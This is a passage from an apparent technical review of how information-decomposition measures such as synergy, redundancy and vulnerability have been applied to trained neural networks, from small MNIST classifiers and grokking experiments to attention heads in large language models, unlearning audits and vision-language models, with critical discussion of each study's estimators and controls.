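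The neurons also split into two groups midway through training. About half continued to gain information about the label, and the rest lost much of what they had, although the network's error rate kept falling. Tax and colleagues had no firm explanation, but one of their suggestions is that the second group came to rely on synergy.

Information counts as "unique" here if the other neuron in the pair lacks it, even if a third neuron has a copy. Tax and colleagues therefore also examined groups of up to 12 neurons in fully trained networks with 20 to 500 hidden neurons. The share of a group's information that required every member was roughly a fifth for pairs, but only 1 or 2% for groups of ten. The network size with the largest share increased with group size, which they interpret as a more distributed code in larger networks. These small shares are uncertain. Ten binary neurons and a ten-class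 label have 10,240 joint states, and Tax and colleagues corrected for bias by subtracting the average shuffled value. This correction is unreliable when the true distribution contains synergy. The study also had no causal test.

### Representational complexity

Ehrlich and colleagues objected that pairs miss any interaction among three or more neurons, and decomposed whole layers instead. They summarized the result in one number, *representational complexity*, which is the average number of neurons an observer must read together to obtain a piece of information about the label:

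C = Σ m(α) Π(α) / I(X;Y)

Π(α) is the amount of information in atom α, and m(α) is the number of neurons in the smallest group that supplies it. C is 1 if single neurons supply all the information, and equals the number of neurons in the layer if an observer needs all of them.

The value of C depends on the redundancy function, which was shared exclusions. When four neurons encode 16 labels in binary, C is 1.67. It would be 1 under a definition that treats each digit as unique information, and 2.5 under Imin. C also depends on how many levels each neuron has. When the label is the XOR of two binary neurons, C is 1.42, because shared exclusions assigns a net 0.585 bits to single neurons. When the neurons have eight levels and the label is the XOR of their thresholded values, Ehrlich and colleagues report 1.89. Values of C are therefore comparable only between layers with the same definition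 and the same kind of neuron.

The main network had three successive hidden layers of five neurons, each limited to eight levels. Five is the practical limit on the number of sources for a full PID. Across 20 training runs, C fell during training and from each layer to the next, so the layers moved towards a code that an observer can read one neuron at a time.

The trend also appeared in the last layers of a network that classified small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. It did not depend on the output format either. When Ehrlich and colleagues had the network output the digit in binary, a format with a C of 1.46, C in the hidden layers still fell below that value after a brief early rise.

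In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues assigned random labels to the images, so the network had to memorize the labels. C peaked as training accuracy rose, then declined on the training images but stayed high on the test images. The researchers suggest that such gaps may help in studying overfitting, but sampling error could explain this one. The network's activity on unseen images cannot depend on their random labels, so any information measured on the test images is due to chance, and chance information appears mainly in large combinations of neurons.

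Two other measures fell over training but did not decrease consistently with depth. The first, local intrinsic dimension, is the number of directions in which activations vary around a typical point, and it does not involve the label. The second, by Reing and colleagues, averages the information about the label in all groups of one neuron, then all groups of two, and so on, and records the gain at each step. If one neuron out of five holds the label and the others are irrelevant, each step adds a fifth of the information, so the average order is 3. Representational complexity is 1, because an observer who picks the right neuron needs no other. Reing's measure therefore also reflects how rare the informative neurons are.

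For wider layers, Ehrlich and colleagues combined neurons into groups of d and treated each group as one source. The true C then lies between the grouped value and d times that value. This range is informative for pairs, but if a layer of 1,000 neurons is split into five groups of 200 and the grouped value is 1, the true value could be anywhere from 1 to 200. Sampling five neurons at random gives no bound, because the sample can miss larger joint codes or a single neuron that makes a joint code unnecessary.

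### Redundancy and vulnerability across layers

A complexity of 1 can mean that the information is in one irreplaceable neuron or that every neuron has a copy. Gutknecht and colleagues distinguished these cases using the average degrees of redundancy and vulnerability, again with the label as the target. They reused trained MNIST networks from Ehrlich and colleagues' work, so the two studies are not independent replications.

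Redundancy rose sharply in all three five-neuron layers during the first epoch, then dipped and rose again in the two deeper ones. At the end of training, the first of the three layers had the lowest redundancy in all ten runs, but the order of the other two varied. Vulnerability fell during training in every layer and run, and remained highest in the first layer. The label could therefore be read from more of the individual neurons, and reading it depended less on particular ones. Networks with six or ten levels per neuron showed the same main trends.

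This seems to conflict with the growing unique information that Tax and colleagues found. Gutknecht and colleagues point out that both results can hold if neurons form subgroups. Suppose five neurons copy one bit of the label and five others copy a second bit. In 25 of the 45 pairs, each neuron has a bit the other lacks, yet the average degree of redundancy is 5 and the average degree of vulnerability is 0.

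But that arrangement probably doesn't describe the Boltzmann machines. In the example, the other 20 pairs each share a full bit, so the average shared information would be 0.44 bits, whereas Tax and colleagues found almost none by the end of training. The two types of network may have learned different codes.

### Which neurons a network can lose

Gutknecht and colleagues tested whether a neuron's vulnerability, which is its own term in the average degree of vulnerability, predicts how much accuracy the network loses without that neuron. They fixed the output of one neuron at a time to zero and measured the loss of accuracy on the test images, covering all 150 neurons in the three layers of the ten networks. The rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) between vulnerability and loss of accuracy was 0.72 overall, and 0.47, 0.61 and 0.83 within the first, second and third layers. Weight size, activation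 statistics and a gradient-based importance score largely failed to predict the loss.

The overall correlation partly reflects differences between layers, and neurons in the same network are not independent, so the reported p-value of less than 10⁻²⁴ overstates the certainty. But the correlation is positive in every layer, and it is also expected on theoretical grounds because vulnerability sets a minimum for the information lost.

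They also trained networks with *dropout*, which silences neurons at random during training, in this case one neuron in a chosen layer for each image. Dropout reduced that layer's vulnerability about a hundredfold and barely changed the network's accuracy. Disabling a neuron then lowered accuracy by less than 0.3% on average, compared with 2.8 to 16.9% in ordinary networks. Disabling a neuron sets it to zero, as dropout does, so part of this resistance may come from training with that value, which is not among an ordinary neuron's eight levels. This objection does not apply to the drop in vulnerability, because Gutknecht and colleagues measured it with dropout switched off.

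Earlier work had linked damage to synergy. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks* (2024), Proca, Rosas and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of ten neurons to output either the first of two input bits or the XOR of both. They used pairs of neurons in one layer as the sources and the entire next layer as the target. They sorted activations into three bins and used MMI to calculate synergy as a share of the joint information. Imin and other binnings gave consistent results.

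They then ranked each neuron by its average synergy with the others in its layer and removed neurons from the top or the bottom of the ranking. Removing the most synergistic neurons did more damage than removing the least synergistic ones, especially in the XOR networks. Dropout raised redundancy in both tasks. With dropout, the copying networks could lose more than half their neurons without harm, but the XOR networks remained sensitive to losing synergistic ones.

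These removals are interventions, but the ranking may partly reflect how much information each neuron carries. Suppose two independent neurons carry 0.2 and 1 bit, and the next layer registers both in full. MMI gives 0.2 bits of synergy, even if the network never combines the two signals. A neuron that is silent for every input has no synergy, and removing it does no harm. To rule this out, an experimenter could compare the ranking with one based on each neuron's individual information about the next layer.

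Gutknecht and colleagues raise a different objection, that high pairwise synergy does not mean the layer loses information when a neuron is removed. If two neurons encode the label as an XOR and a third copies the label, the first two have maximal synergy, but the layer can lose either one without losing information about the label. Vulnerability is zero in this case, so it is the better-founded predictor of how much information the layer loses. Removing a neuron may still damage a trained network more than that loss suggests.

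Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, used retraining instead of removal. They trained 20 MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 20 neurons. In each layer, they searched for the groups of neurons that, together with the label, had the lowest and highest O-information. They tested all groups of six neurons and then added one neuron at a time. They estimated entropies by applying the Gaussian copula estimator to the neurons' values before the activation function.

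One experiment tested whether the most synergistic groups mattered by resetting those neurons to their initial weights and retraining them with the rest of the network frozen. Accuracy fell less than when the same was done with randomly chosen neurons or with the neurons that individually carried the most information about the label. Choosing neurons by their individual information did no better than choosing them at random.

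This is evidence that choosing neurons as a group helps, but synergy may not be the reason. The neurons with the most individual information may be near-copies of each other, whereas a search for low O-information avoids copies. A group chosen for its joint information about the label would be a fairer comparison.

### Networks that learn several tasks

Proca and colleagues also tested whether synergy increases when a network has to combine more sources of information. In a simulated three-dimensional arena, the types of barrier around an agent encoded two bits, and their XOR determined whether the reward lay ahead or behind. Synergy rose when the agents moved on to a three-bit version, although they never learned it perfectly. It did not rise when the new task only lengthened the path to the reward.

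In a second experiment, Proca and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which feed their hidden state back to themselves at each time step, to judge which of two stimuli was stronger. The stimuli arrived through one of two sets of inputs, which they call modalities. Each network learned two tasks, either one after the other or mixed together. When the tasks used different modalities, mixed training gave higher accuracy and more synergy, because networks trained in sequence partly forgot the first task. When both tasks used the same modality, the training order made little difference.

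They conclude that synergy supports the flexible integration of modalities. The association is consistent across their experiments, but using MMI makes it hard to interpret. As in the two-bit copy, MMI assigns 1 bit of synergy to a network that merely stores two independent input bits, but none to a network that stores only one. Measured synergy can therefore increase when a network attends to more inputs, even if it doesn't integrate them.

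One of their results fits this pattern. With dropout, networks that copied the first input bit learned to ignore the second, and both the redundancy and the synergy of the inputs fell. In the XOR networks, which need both bits, neither fell. Imin has the same weakness as MMI, so agreement between the two does not rule out the problem. Repeating the pairwise analysis with BROJA, which lacks this weakness, would show how much of the reported synergy remains.

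### Synergy before grokking

*Grokking* is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has memorized its training examples. It is easiest to produce with modular addition, where the network must learn (a + b) mod p. In *Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition*, Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2024) looked for early signs of grokking in the O-information of the hidden layer. They set p to 97 and trained on 40% of the 9,409 possible pairs (a, b). The network had one hidden layer of 250 neurons, and they trained it from five random seeds.

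To keep the search manageable, they clustered the neurons into ten groups with similar activations and treated each group as one variable. They used the Gaussian copula estimator to calculate O-information for every combination of two to ten groups. They took the lowest value as the network's synergy and the highest as its redundancy. The calculation included no target variable, so neither value measures information about the correct answer.

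They varied *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step and so favours simpler solutions. At a weight decay of 0.1, they describe five phases:

| Phase | Synergy | Redundancy | Performance on new sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learning | Low | High | |
| Emergence | Rises quickly | Falls | Loss peaks |
| Divergence | Falls | Falls | Small second peak in loss |
| Delayed emergence | Rises quickly | Rises quickly | |
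| Decoupling | Falls | Rises | Accuracy improves |

The most synergistic combination grew during both emergence phases and shrank during divergence. With a weight decay of 2, synergy had a larger early peak, and decoupling followed immediately. Networks with no weight decay but large initial weights also went directly to an emergence phase, although redundancy fell well before synergy rose.

Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early synergy peak predicts grokking. Networks with a weight decay of 0.1 or 2 had such a peak and later grokked, while those with 10 or 50 had lower synergy and never grokked. But weight decays of 10 and 50 are extreme. At the learning rate they used, 10 removes 30% of every weight at each step, and 50 reverses every weight's sign. A network that can hardly learn would probably score low on many measures of its activity. Clauw and colleagues call for more models and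 statistical tests.

Clauw and colleagues also trained the most synergistic subnetworks alone, with all other neurons set to zero. At a weight decay of 2, the subnetwork grokked in fewer epochs than the full network, and at 0.1 it reached similar accuracy. However, in the models with a clear emergence phase, the neurons left out of the subnetwork did not perform much worse when trained alone. If synergy during emergence identified the neurons responsible for generalization, this difference should have been large. They suggest that finding the right neurons may require better clustering.

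Clustering also affects the phases. It merges similar neurons, so O-information computed over the clusters misses most of the layer's redundancy and any joint code among neurons in the same cluster. If the clusters change during training, O-information can change simply because it is being computed over different variables.

The copula estimator is a more serious problem because it captures only pairwise correlation, and modular addition extends XOR to larger numbers. For the two inputs and their sum modulo 97, the true O-information is −6.6 bits, but the copula estimator gives 0. The reported synergy must therefore come from correlations among the clusters, and the method could miss the kind of joint dependence that defines the task. Neurons that output zero for many inputs also have tied ranks. Clauw and colleagues avoided these ties in their earlier MNIST study by taking values before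 the activation function, but here they took them afterwards.

Later work proposed a simpler account. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, analyzed modular arithmetic in a one-layer transformer, which represents each number as a vector called an embedding. They argue that weight decay spaces the embeddings evenly, and that many earlier indicators of grokking succeed because they indirectly track this spacing. Their own indicator is the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers:

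(1/p) Σ ‖φ(i + 1) − φ(i)‖

Here φ(i) is the embedding of the number i. According to Gu and colleagues, this distance closely follows the loss on new examples. They also argue that even spacing is not enough for grokking, because the choice of training examples limits how accurate the network can become on new ones.

Their theory does not directly explain grokking in the networks that Clauw and colleagues trained without weight decay. But it suggests testing the synergy peak by training networks on sums that cover the possible inputs too unevenly for full generalization. If the peak still appears, it reflects how the weights become organized and does not predict success on new sums.

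### An autoencoder with up to 2,048 units

Gutknecht and colleagues treated every neuron in a wide layer as a separate source, which was not possible with any of the classifiers in these experiments. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image through a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs it, and trained it on 100,000 face images. The input image was the target, and the sources were up to 2,048 eight-level units per layer. When the middle layer had 128 units, the layers after it had more redundancy than layers of the same size before it, and vulnerability was zero in every layer, within numerical error.

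The study shows that the calculation is feasible, but the values are less informative than those for the classifier. The layer is so wide that almost every image will have its own pattern of activations, even if one unit is left out. This fixes the joint information at 16.6 bits, the entropy of 100,000 equally likely images, and forces vulnerability to zero. The average degree of redundancy is then just the sum of the single units' information divided by 16.6.

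Vulnerability was measurable in networks with only 12 to 20 units in the middle layer. The smaller networks had higher vulnerability, by up to about a hundredfold, and lower redundancy. This fits the intuition that a network with fewer units has less room to duplicate information. The result also reflects the size of the dataset, because a unit is indispensable here only if some training images produce the same activity in all the other units.

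### Why the depth profiles disagree

Four of the studies compared layers at different depths, with apparently conflicting results:

| Study | Target | Units and measure | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich and colleagues | Label | Five neurons; representational complexity | An observer needs fewer neurons |
| Gutknecht and colleagues | Label | Five neurons; average degrees | More redundancy and less vulnerability after the first of three layers |
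| Clauw and colleagues | None; label included as a variable | Groups from 20 neurons; O-information, Gaussian copula | Redundancy dominates the first layer, synergy the last |
| Proca and colleagues | Next layer | Pairs; MMI, binned activations | Most synergy between the input and the first layer |

The sharpest conflict is between Clauw and colleagues, who found synergy in the last layer, and the two studies that found simple, redundant codes in deeper layers. Their different measures could explain it. For example, a layer might learn a perfect *one-hot code*, in which each of ten neurons responds to a different digit. Its representational complexity is 1, its average degree of redundancy is 1.41 and its average degree of vulnerability is 0. By these measures, the code has no synergy. Yet the O-information of the ten neurons is −1.95 bits, which indicates synergy, because the neurons constrain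 each other. If nine are silent, the tenth must be active.

Adding the label to the group changes the O-information to +1.37 bits. Clauw and colleagues included the label, so exact values would have suggested redundancy. But the copula estimator treats the digit labels as ordered quantities, so renumbering the classes would change its result. If the neurons in the one-hot code have a little independent noise, the estimator gives values just below zero both with and without the label. Clauw and colleagues' finding of synergy in the last layer is therefore compatible with a code that an observer can read one neuron at a time.

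Clauw and colleagues also searched for the most extreme groups in each layer and compared those, whereas representational complexity and the average degrees describe the layer as a whole. A layer can contain one strongly synergistic group and still hold most of its label information redundantly.

Proca and colleagues' profile instead describes how one layer determines the next. The two input bits in their logic-gate networks are independent, so if the first hidden layer preserves both, MMI classifies half of the information as synergy whatever the task. All later neurons depend on the same two bits, so their information tends to overlap more and less of it can be synergy. Proca and colleagues call their layer comparison preliminary and note that they did not control for the number of units, which was two in the input and ten in each hidden layer.

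"First layer" also means different layers in different papers. In Clauw et al., it is the layer that receives the pixels, where neurons compute weighted sums of the same image and are likely to be correlated. Ehrlich et al. and Gutknecht et al. began their comparison at the third hidden layer, because only the last three had the same small size.

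## Measurements in large trained models

The exact calculations that work for layers of five neurons are impossible for a large language model, whose layers have thousands of continuous units. Researchers therefore first reduce the model to a few variables, such as one number per attention head or one vector for a whole layer. Their conclusions depend heavily on what that reduction discards.

### One number per attention head

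Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy among the attention heads of models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, and among the experts of DeepSeek V2 Lite Chat. They wrote 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, and had each model generate 100 tokens (words or parts of words) in response to each. At every token, they recorded the length, or norm, of each head's output vector, giving 100 numbers per head for each prompt.

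They then applied ΦID to every pair of heads, treating each token as a time step. They kept only persistent synergy and persistent redundancy, which is information that each head carries at both the current token and the next. For each head, they averaged each atom over the prompts and all of its partners. They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, then took the difference between each head's two ranks.

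In all the model families, the average score by layer formed an inverted U. Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, and those in the early and late layers as the most redundant. The experts in the DeepSeek model followed the same pattern. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues call the middle layers a "synergistic core". Studies of small networks found different profiles. Proca and colleagues measured the most synergy between the input and the first hidden layer, and Clauw and colleagues found the most in the last.

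The inverted U is absent from untrained networks. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues repeated the analysis on the published training checkpoints of the language model Pythia-1B and found that the pattern emerged gradually. The architecture stays the same throughout training, so it cannot explain the pattern by itself. But many statistics of a network change as it learns, so this change need not be a sign of ability.

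They also treated the pairwise values as connection strengths in a network of heads. The synergy network had higher global efficiency, meaning shorter paths between heads, while the redundancy network was more modular, meaning it split more clearly into groups. Luppi and colleagues had found the same contrast in human brain scans, using the same two atoms. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues see this as evidence that biological and artificial intelligence converge on one way of organising information.

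Part of the resemblance may come from the measures. If one head's norm closely follows a second's, and the second's closely follows a third's, the first and third must also be similar. Networks built from shared information therefore tend to form groups in almost any system.

### What the ranking measures

The norm discards the direction of a head's output, which likely carries most of the content. If a head outputs one vector for past-tense sentences and the opposite vector for present-tense sentences, the norm is the same in both cases and carries no information about tense. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the norm is a simplification. They also left out the model's other main component, the multilayer perceptrons, which hold a large share of its parameters.

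The analysis has no task target either. It measures the information that two norms carry about the same two norms one token later, not about the next word or the correct answer. ΦID does not capture an early head's influence on a later one while the model processes a single token, because that influence occurs within one time step.

The averaging also makes the method insensitive to small joint codes. In a model with 300 heads, a strongly synergistic pair contributes only one of the 299 values in each member's average, and a code that needs three heads may not be detectable in any pair. Because the scores are ranks, some heads will score high even if the model has very little synergy overall. A head can also rise in the ranking just by having little redundancy.

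The study's choice of redundancy function is unclear. The methods section gives the formula for Imin, which handles only one target and so is not enough for ΦID. Riedl and Rosas describe the study as using MMI. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied the same method in *Spontaneous Functional Differentiation in Large Language Models*. They gave the complete two-sided formula, which is MMI, although they too label it Imin.

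The choice matters because the MMI version of ΦID gives even independent units persistent synergy, equal to twice the information that the less predictable one carries about its own next state. Suppose the norms of two heads are normally distributed, and each has a correlation of 0.8 with its own value at the next token. Each then carries 0.74 bits about its next value. If each head's next value depends only on its own present value and fresh noise, the two atoms depend on how strongly the heads are correlated with each other:

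| Correlation between the heads | Persistent redundancy, bits | Persistent synergy, bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Synergy is the larger atom in every row, even though neither head influences the other, and it is largest when the heads are unrelated. Under MMI, a head can therefore rank as highly synergistic because its norm changes smoothly and independently of the others. Middle-layer heads might behave this way if, for example, they follow the topic of a passage while early heads react to individual words.

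A researcher could test this explanation by pairing one head's series from one prompt with another head's series from a different prompt. The two cannot have interacted, so any synergy that remains must have another source. If the middle layers still ranked highest, the inverted U would not be evidence of integration.

The series are also short, with 99 transitions between tokens per response, and successive transitions are not independent. Averaging over 60 prompts makes the scores more stable but does not remove a bias that every series shares.

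### Ablation and noise

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether the highly ranked heads matter by disabling them one after another, starting with the most synergistic. They measured the change in behaviour as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities of the intact and the damaged model. Both models received text written by the intact one, so early differences could not compound. In all four models, disabling units in order of synergy changed the predictions more than disabling them in random order, which they repeated five times.

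A second test measured how much accuracy fell on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, when random noise was added to the weights of selected heads or to all the parameters of selected experts. Noise in the 25% most synergistic heads reduced accuracy much more than noise in random heads, and noise in the most redundant heads reduced it the least.

These interventions show that the ranking identifies units the models depend on. They do not show that the units matter because of synergy. Any head with information that no other head has will also cause damage when it is removed. The following table gives the loss of information about a target, in bits, for three pairs of heads, assuming the best possible readout of whatever remains:

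| The two heads hold | Loss without the first | Loss without the second | Loss without both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one bit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two different bits | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One bit as their XOR | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Removing a single head does equal damage in the last two cases, so only removing both heads distinguishes them. In general, the sum of the two separate losses minus the joint loss equals synergy minus redundancy. An experimenter can therefore look for pairs of heads whose joint removal does less damage than the two separate removals combined. Curves of total damage as more heads are removed do not provide this comparison.

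Position in the network is another possible explanation. The most synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, while random heads come from all over the model. Zhang and colleagues found that skipping a middle layer disturbed later computation the most. A fairer control would therefore draw random heads from the same layers as the synergistic ones.

Earlier pruning studies suggested that middle layers are largely dispensable, because models often perform well without some of them. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues argue that those studies used tasks that require little integration of information. Their result on MATH is consistent with this argument, but a direct test would have to compare the same ablations on tasks that differ only in how much integration they require.

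### Training half of the heads

If a model combines information in its synergistic heads, training those heads should improve the model more than training other heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics. They updated only the most synergistic half of the heads, the most redundant half or a random half, and ran each condition five times.

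In the supervised version, the model learned to reproduce solutions from the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset, and accuracy on MATH did not differ significantly among the three choices. In the reinforcement learning version, the model attempted problems from the MATH training set and was rewarded for its better attempts, and the synergistic half gave the highest accuracy. The effect size was measured with Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the variation between runs, with a correction for small samples. It was about 1.4 compared with random heads and 5.0 compared with redundant ones.

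A large g does not necessarily mean that the model solved many more problems, because a small gain gives a large g if the runs are very consistent. With five runs per group, a g of 1.4 is only just significant in an ordinary t-test (p ≈ 0.04), and its 95% confidence interval extends from about 0 to 2.8. The evidence for a difference between synergistic and redundant heads is much stronger. If the variation between runs was similar in all three groups, most of that difference comes from the redundant half doing worse than a random half, and the rest from the synergistic half doing better than a random half.

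For each reinforcement learning run, the researchers reported the best of six checkpoints, chosen by accuracy on the benchmark itself. This raises the scores of all three groups, and raises them most where accuracy fluctuates most. The experiment also has the same problem with position as the ablations. Training random heads from the middle layers would show whether the synergy ranking adds anything to the choice of layer.

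Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues attribute the contrast between the two training methods to reinforcement learning promoting generalisation, while supervised training promotes memorisation, which can happen anywhere in the network. But the two versions were also trained on different data, so the method may not be the reason for the contrast.

### Easier and harder questions

Zhang and colleagues recorded head norms in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, mainly on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. In Qwen3-8B-Base, heads in layers 11 to 23 were mostly synergistic, and those in earlier and later layers were mostly redundant. Removing the synergistic heads first again reduced performance the most. The paper reports a performance loss of up to 400%, which cannot be a fall in accuracy because accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%.

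Their new claim is that the division depends on difficulty. They compared the easy and challenging questions in ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. On a map of the heads, synergistic and redundant heads were mixed together for the easy questions but formed separate clusters for the challenging ones. Zhang and colleagues call this a phase transition and suggest that the model avoids specialisation on simple tasks to save energy.

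The evidence is too weak to support either conclusion. A phase transition is an abrupt change as some quantity varies gradually, and comparing two sets of questions cannot show whether a change is abrupt. The sets may also differ in wording and length, which could affect the norms. "Energy" here is a formula for how much a layer changes the activations. A model of this type performs essentially the same operations in each layer for every token, however hard the question is, so a smaller change in the activations saves no computation.

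The study confirms that the inverted U appears with different prompts. It is weaker support for the interpretation, because it uses the same norms, pairs and two atoms. If smooth, independent norms produce the pattern in one study, they will also produce it in the other.

### Decompositions with a named target

Naming a target makes a synergy value easier to interpret, because it is then information about something specific. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, asked what models still encode about data they were supposed to forget. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026), in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*, measured how far 26 models rely on images and on text. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*,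 looked for repetition in written reasoning. Only the first is mainly about internal representations:

| | Goel and colleagues | Xiu and colleagues | Halder and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Final-layer activations before and after unlearning | Image embeddings and text embeddings | Earlier reasoning steps and the current step |
| Target | Whether a text belongs to the data to be forgotten | The model's own answer | The final answer |
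| Redundancy function | What two agreeing probes can both read | BROJA | BROJA |
| Estimator | RINE, with linear probes | BATCH, a neural network | CVX, on clustered text embeddings |
| What it examines | Internal representations | Inputs and outputs, plus a layer-by-layer analysis | Written text only |

### What "unlearned" models still encode

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a model without retraining it from scratch. Developers usually check the result by examining the model's output, but the model's activations may still contain information that no longer appears in its output.

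Goel and colleagues compared five unlearning methods on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One of their two benchmarks, TOFU, consists of facts about 200 invented authors, some of whom the model has to forget. The researchers trained one linear probe on the original model's final layer and another on the unlearned model's. Both probes predicted whether a text belonged to the data to be forgotten, and the training penalised disagreement between them. The redundancy is the information that the agreeing probes provide, which the researchers call "residual knowledge". They call the original model's unique information "unlearned knowledge".

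The first two rows of the table give their results for Llama, in bits. The last adds them up:

| | Gradient ascent | Gradient difference | NPO | SimNPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual knowledge | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Unlearned knowledge | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sum | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

A Llama model retrained without the data had only 0.002 bits of residual knowledge. This control suggests that the probes were not simply recognising the forgotten texts by their subject or wording. Residual knowledge can also differ between models that score the same on a test of their output. In Gemma, NPO and SimNPO scored the same on how well the model's output imitated a retrained model's, but their residual knowledge was 0.23 and 0.13 bits, respectively.

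By the PID equations, redundancy plus the original model's unique information equals all the information that the original model carries about membership. This sum should be the same for every unlearning method, because the original model does not change. But it rises from 0.63 to 0.89 bits, with a similar rise for Gemma and Qwen. The estimates are therefore not all on the same scale, and small differences between methods are unreliable. The gap between gradient ascent and RMU is probably large enough to be reliable anyway.

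Residual knowledge also correlated with the success of two attacks that recover forgotten information. One attack briefly trains the model on harmless examples, and the other removes a direction from its activations. The correlations ranged from 0.45 to 0.71 across the three model families, and each was higher than the correlation for a standard test of whether a text was in the training data.

Goel and colleagues point out that their estimator gives a lower bound, so a high value is a reliable warning, but a value near zero can't certify that unlearning succeeded, although they suggest that it might. The information could be in an earlier layer or in a form that no linear probe can read. Residual knowledge also excludes the unlearned model's own unique information. If unlearning makes forgotten texts stand out in some new way, an attacker could still identify them, so an auditor should also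 report the total information in the unlearned model.

The study does not report synergy, which here would be membership information available only to someone who can compare the two models. Such information could matter if a developer had already released the original model.

### Image and text in vision-language models

Xiu and colleagues studied 26 models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions about images. To find out what the image or the text contributes alone, they replaced the other's embeddings with random noise of the same mean and variance. Their estimator then trains a neural network to find the distribution that BROJA requires. The target is the model's own answer, so the values do not depend on whether the answer is correct.

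Redundancy and the image's unique information were mostly small. Synergy was high on a general benchmark, MMBench, and on POPE, which asks whether an object is present. The text's unique information was more important on Reefknot, which tests relations between objects, and on PMC-VQA, which contains medical questions. Across the models, accuracy was correlated with synergy, most strongly on the first two benchmarks:

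| Rank correlation across 26 models | MMBench | POPE | Reefknot | PMC-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy and accuracy | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 | 0.43 |
| Text's unique information and accuracy | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.31 | 0.41 |
| Synergy and accuracy lost without the image | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The small atoms arise because a model that sees an image but no question has little reason to prefer answer A to answer B. If it always considers the options equally likely, the image alone carries no information about the answer, so redundancy and the image's unique information must both be zero. The text's unique information is then all the information the text alone provides about the answer, and synergy is the information the image adds once the text is known. Any PID without negative atoms would give the same result.

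In this situation, synergy measures how much the model's answer depends on the image, which is a weaker property than the "fusion" of image and text that Xiu and colleagues infer. Their validation is also less independent than it seems. They found that removing the image reduced accuracy more in models with higher synergy, but both synergy and the drop in accuracy reflect how much the answer changes without the image.

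Another result fits this reading. When Xiu and colleagues summarised the embeddings in three different ways, the synergy of two Qwen models on MMBench stayed the same to three decimal places. They present this as evidence of robustness. It also suggests that the estimate depends almost entirely on the answer probabilities and hardly at all on the embeddings that serve as sources.

The correlation with accuracy may partly reflect how well models follow instructions. Xiu and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right letter, and if a model gave the listed options too little total probability, they replaced its probabilities with equal ones. A model that tends to answer in full sentences could therefore score low on both accuracy and synergy, even if it uses the image well.

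Some of the values also look too large. In a worked example with four options, the atoms add up to 2.44 for one model and 2.23 for another, although the average information about a four-way choice cannot exceed 2 bits. The comparisons between model families are probably more reliable than the absolute amounts. The Qwen and InternVL families had relatively high synergy on all kinds of questions, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian relied more on the text.

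Xiu and colleagues looked inside the models with the *logit lens*, which applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, as if the computation had ended there. Synergy typically appeared in the middle-to-late layers and rose sharply at the last one, while the information unique to the text grew until just before the end and then fell. This is compatible with the synergistic core in language models, because the two findings involve different units, targets and redundancy functions. The logit lens can detect only information that is already in the form of an answer, and it gave no meaningful predictions for two of the six models.

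They also retrained two versions of LLaVA-1.5 and measured them at eight points during training. Synergy stayed low while the models learned to align image embeddings with text embeddings, and increased when they learned to follow instructions about images. The text's unique information increased in the same stage, more so in the larger model. A model that cannot yet follow the answer format would also show little information at first, so the increase may not come entirely from better use of images.

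### Repetition in written reasoning

Halder and colleagues applied PID to the reasoning that models write before answering a mathematics problem. Their method, SLIDER, compares the information that each step and all the steps before it carry about the final answer. A step counts as repetitive if the redundant information exceeds both the step's unique information and the synergy by a chosen factor.

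Estimating a distribution requires more than one solution, so they had another language model rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers. They converted the earlier steps, the current step and the answer to embeddings with a small text-encoding model, sorted each set of embeddings into ten clusters, and calculated the BROJA atoms from the cluster frequencies. The rewritten solutions did not come from the model whose reasoning they were studying, and the method does not use that model's activations, so it can show that a text repeats itself but not how the model reached its answer.

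Sampling bias is severe at this scale. Ten clusters for each of three variables give 1,000 possible combinations, but there are at most 50 samples. If all three variables were independent and the clusters equally likely, the plug-in estimate would average 1.17 bits for each source and 2.79 bits for both together, although the true values would be zero. The largest possible value is 3.3 bits. Halder and colleagues also examined a few problems with 1,000 variants, but the estimates still depended on the number of clusters. For one step, increasing it from 10 to 20 raised the estimated synergy from 0.12 to 0.34 and the redundancy from 0.36 to 0.50. The largest atom stayed the same, which is somewhat reassuring because the method depends on comparing atoms.

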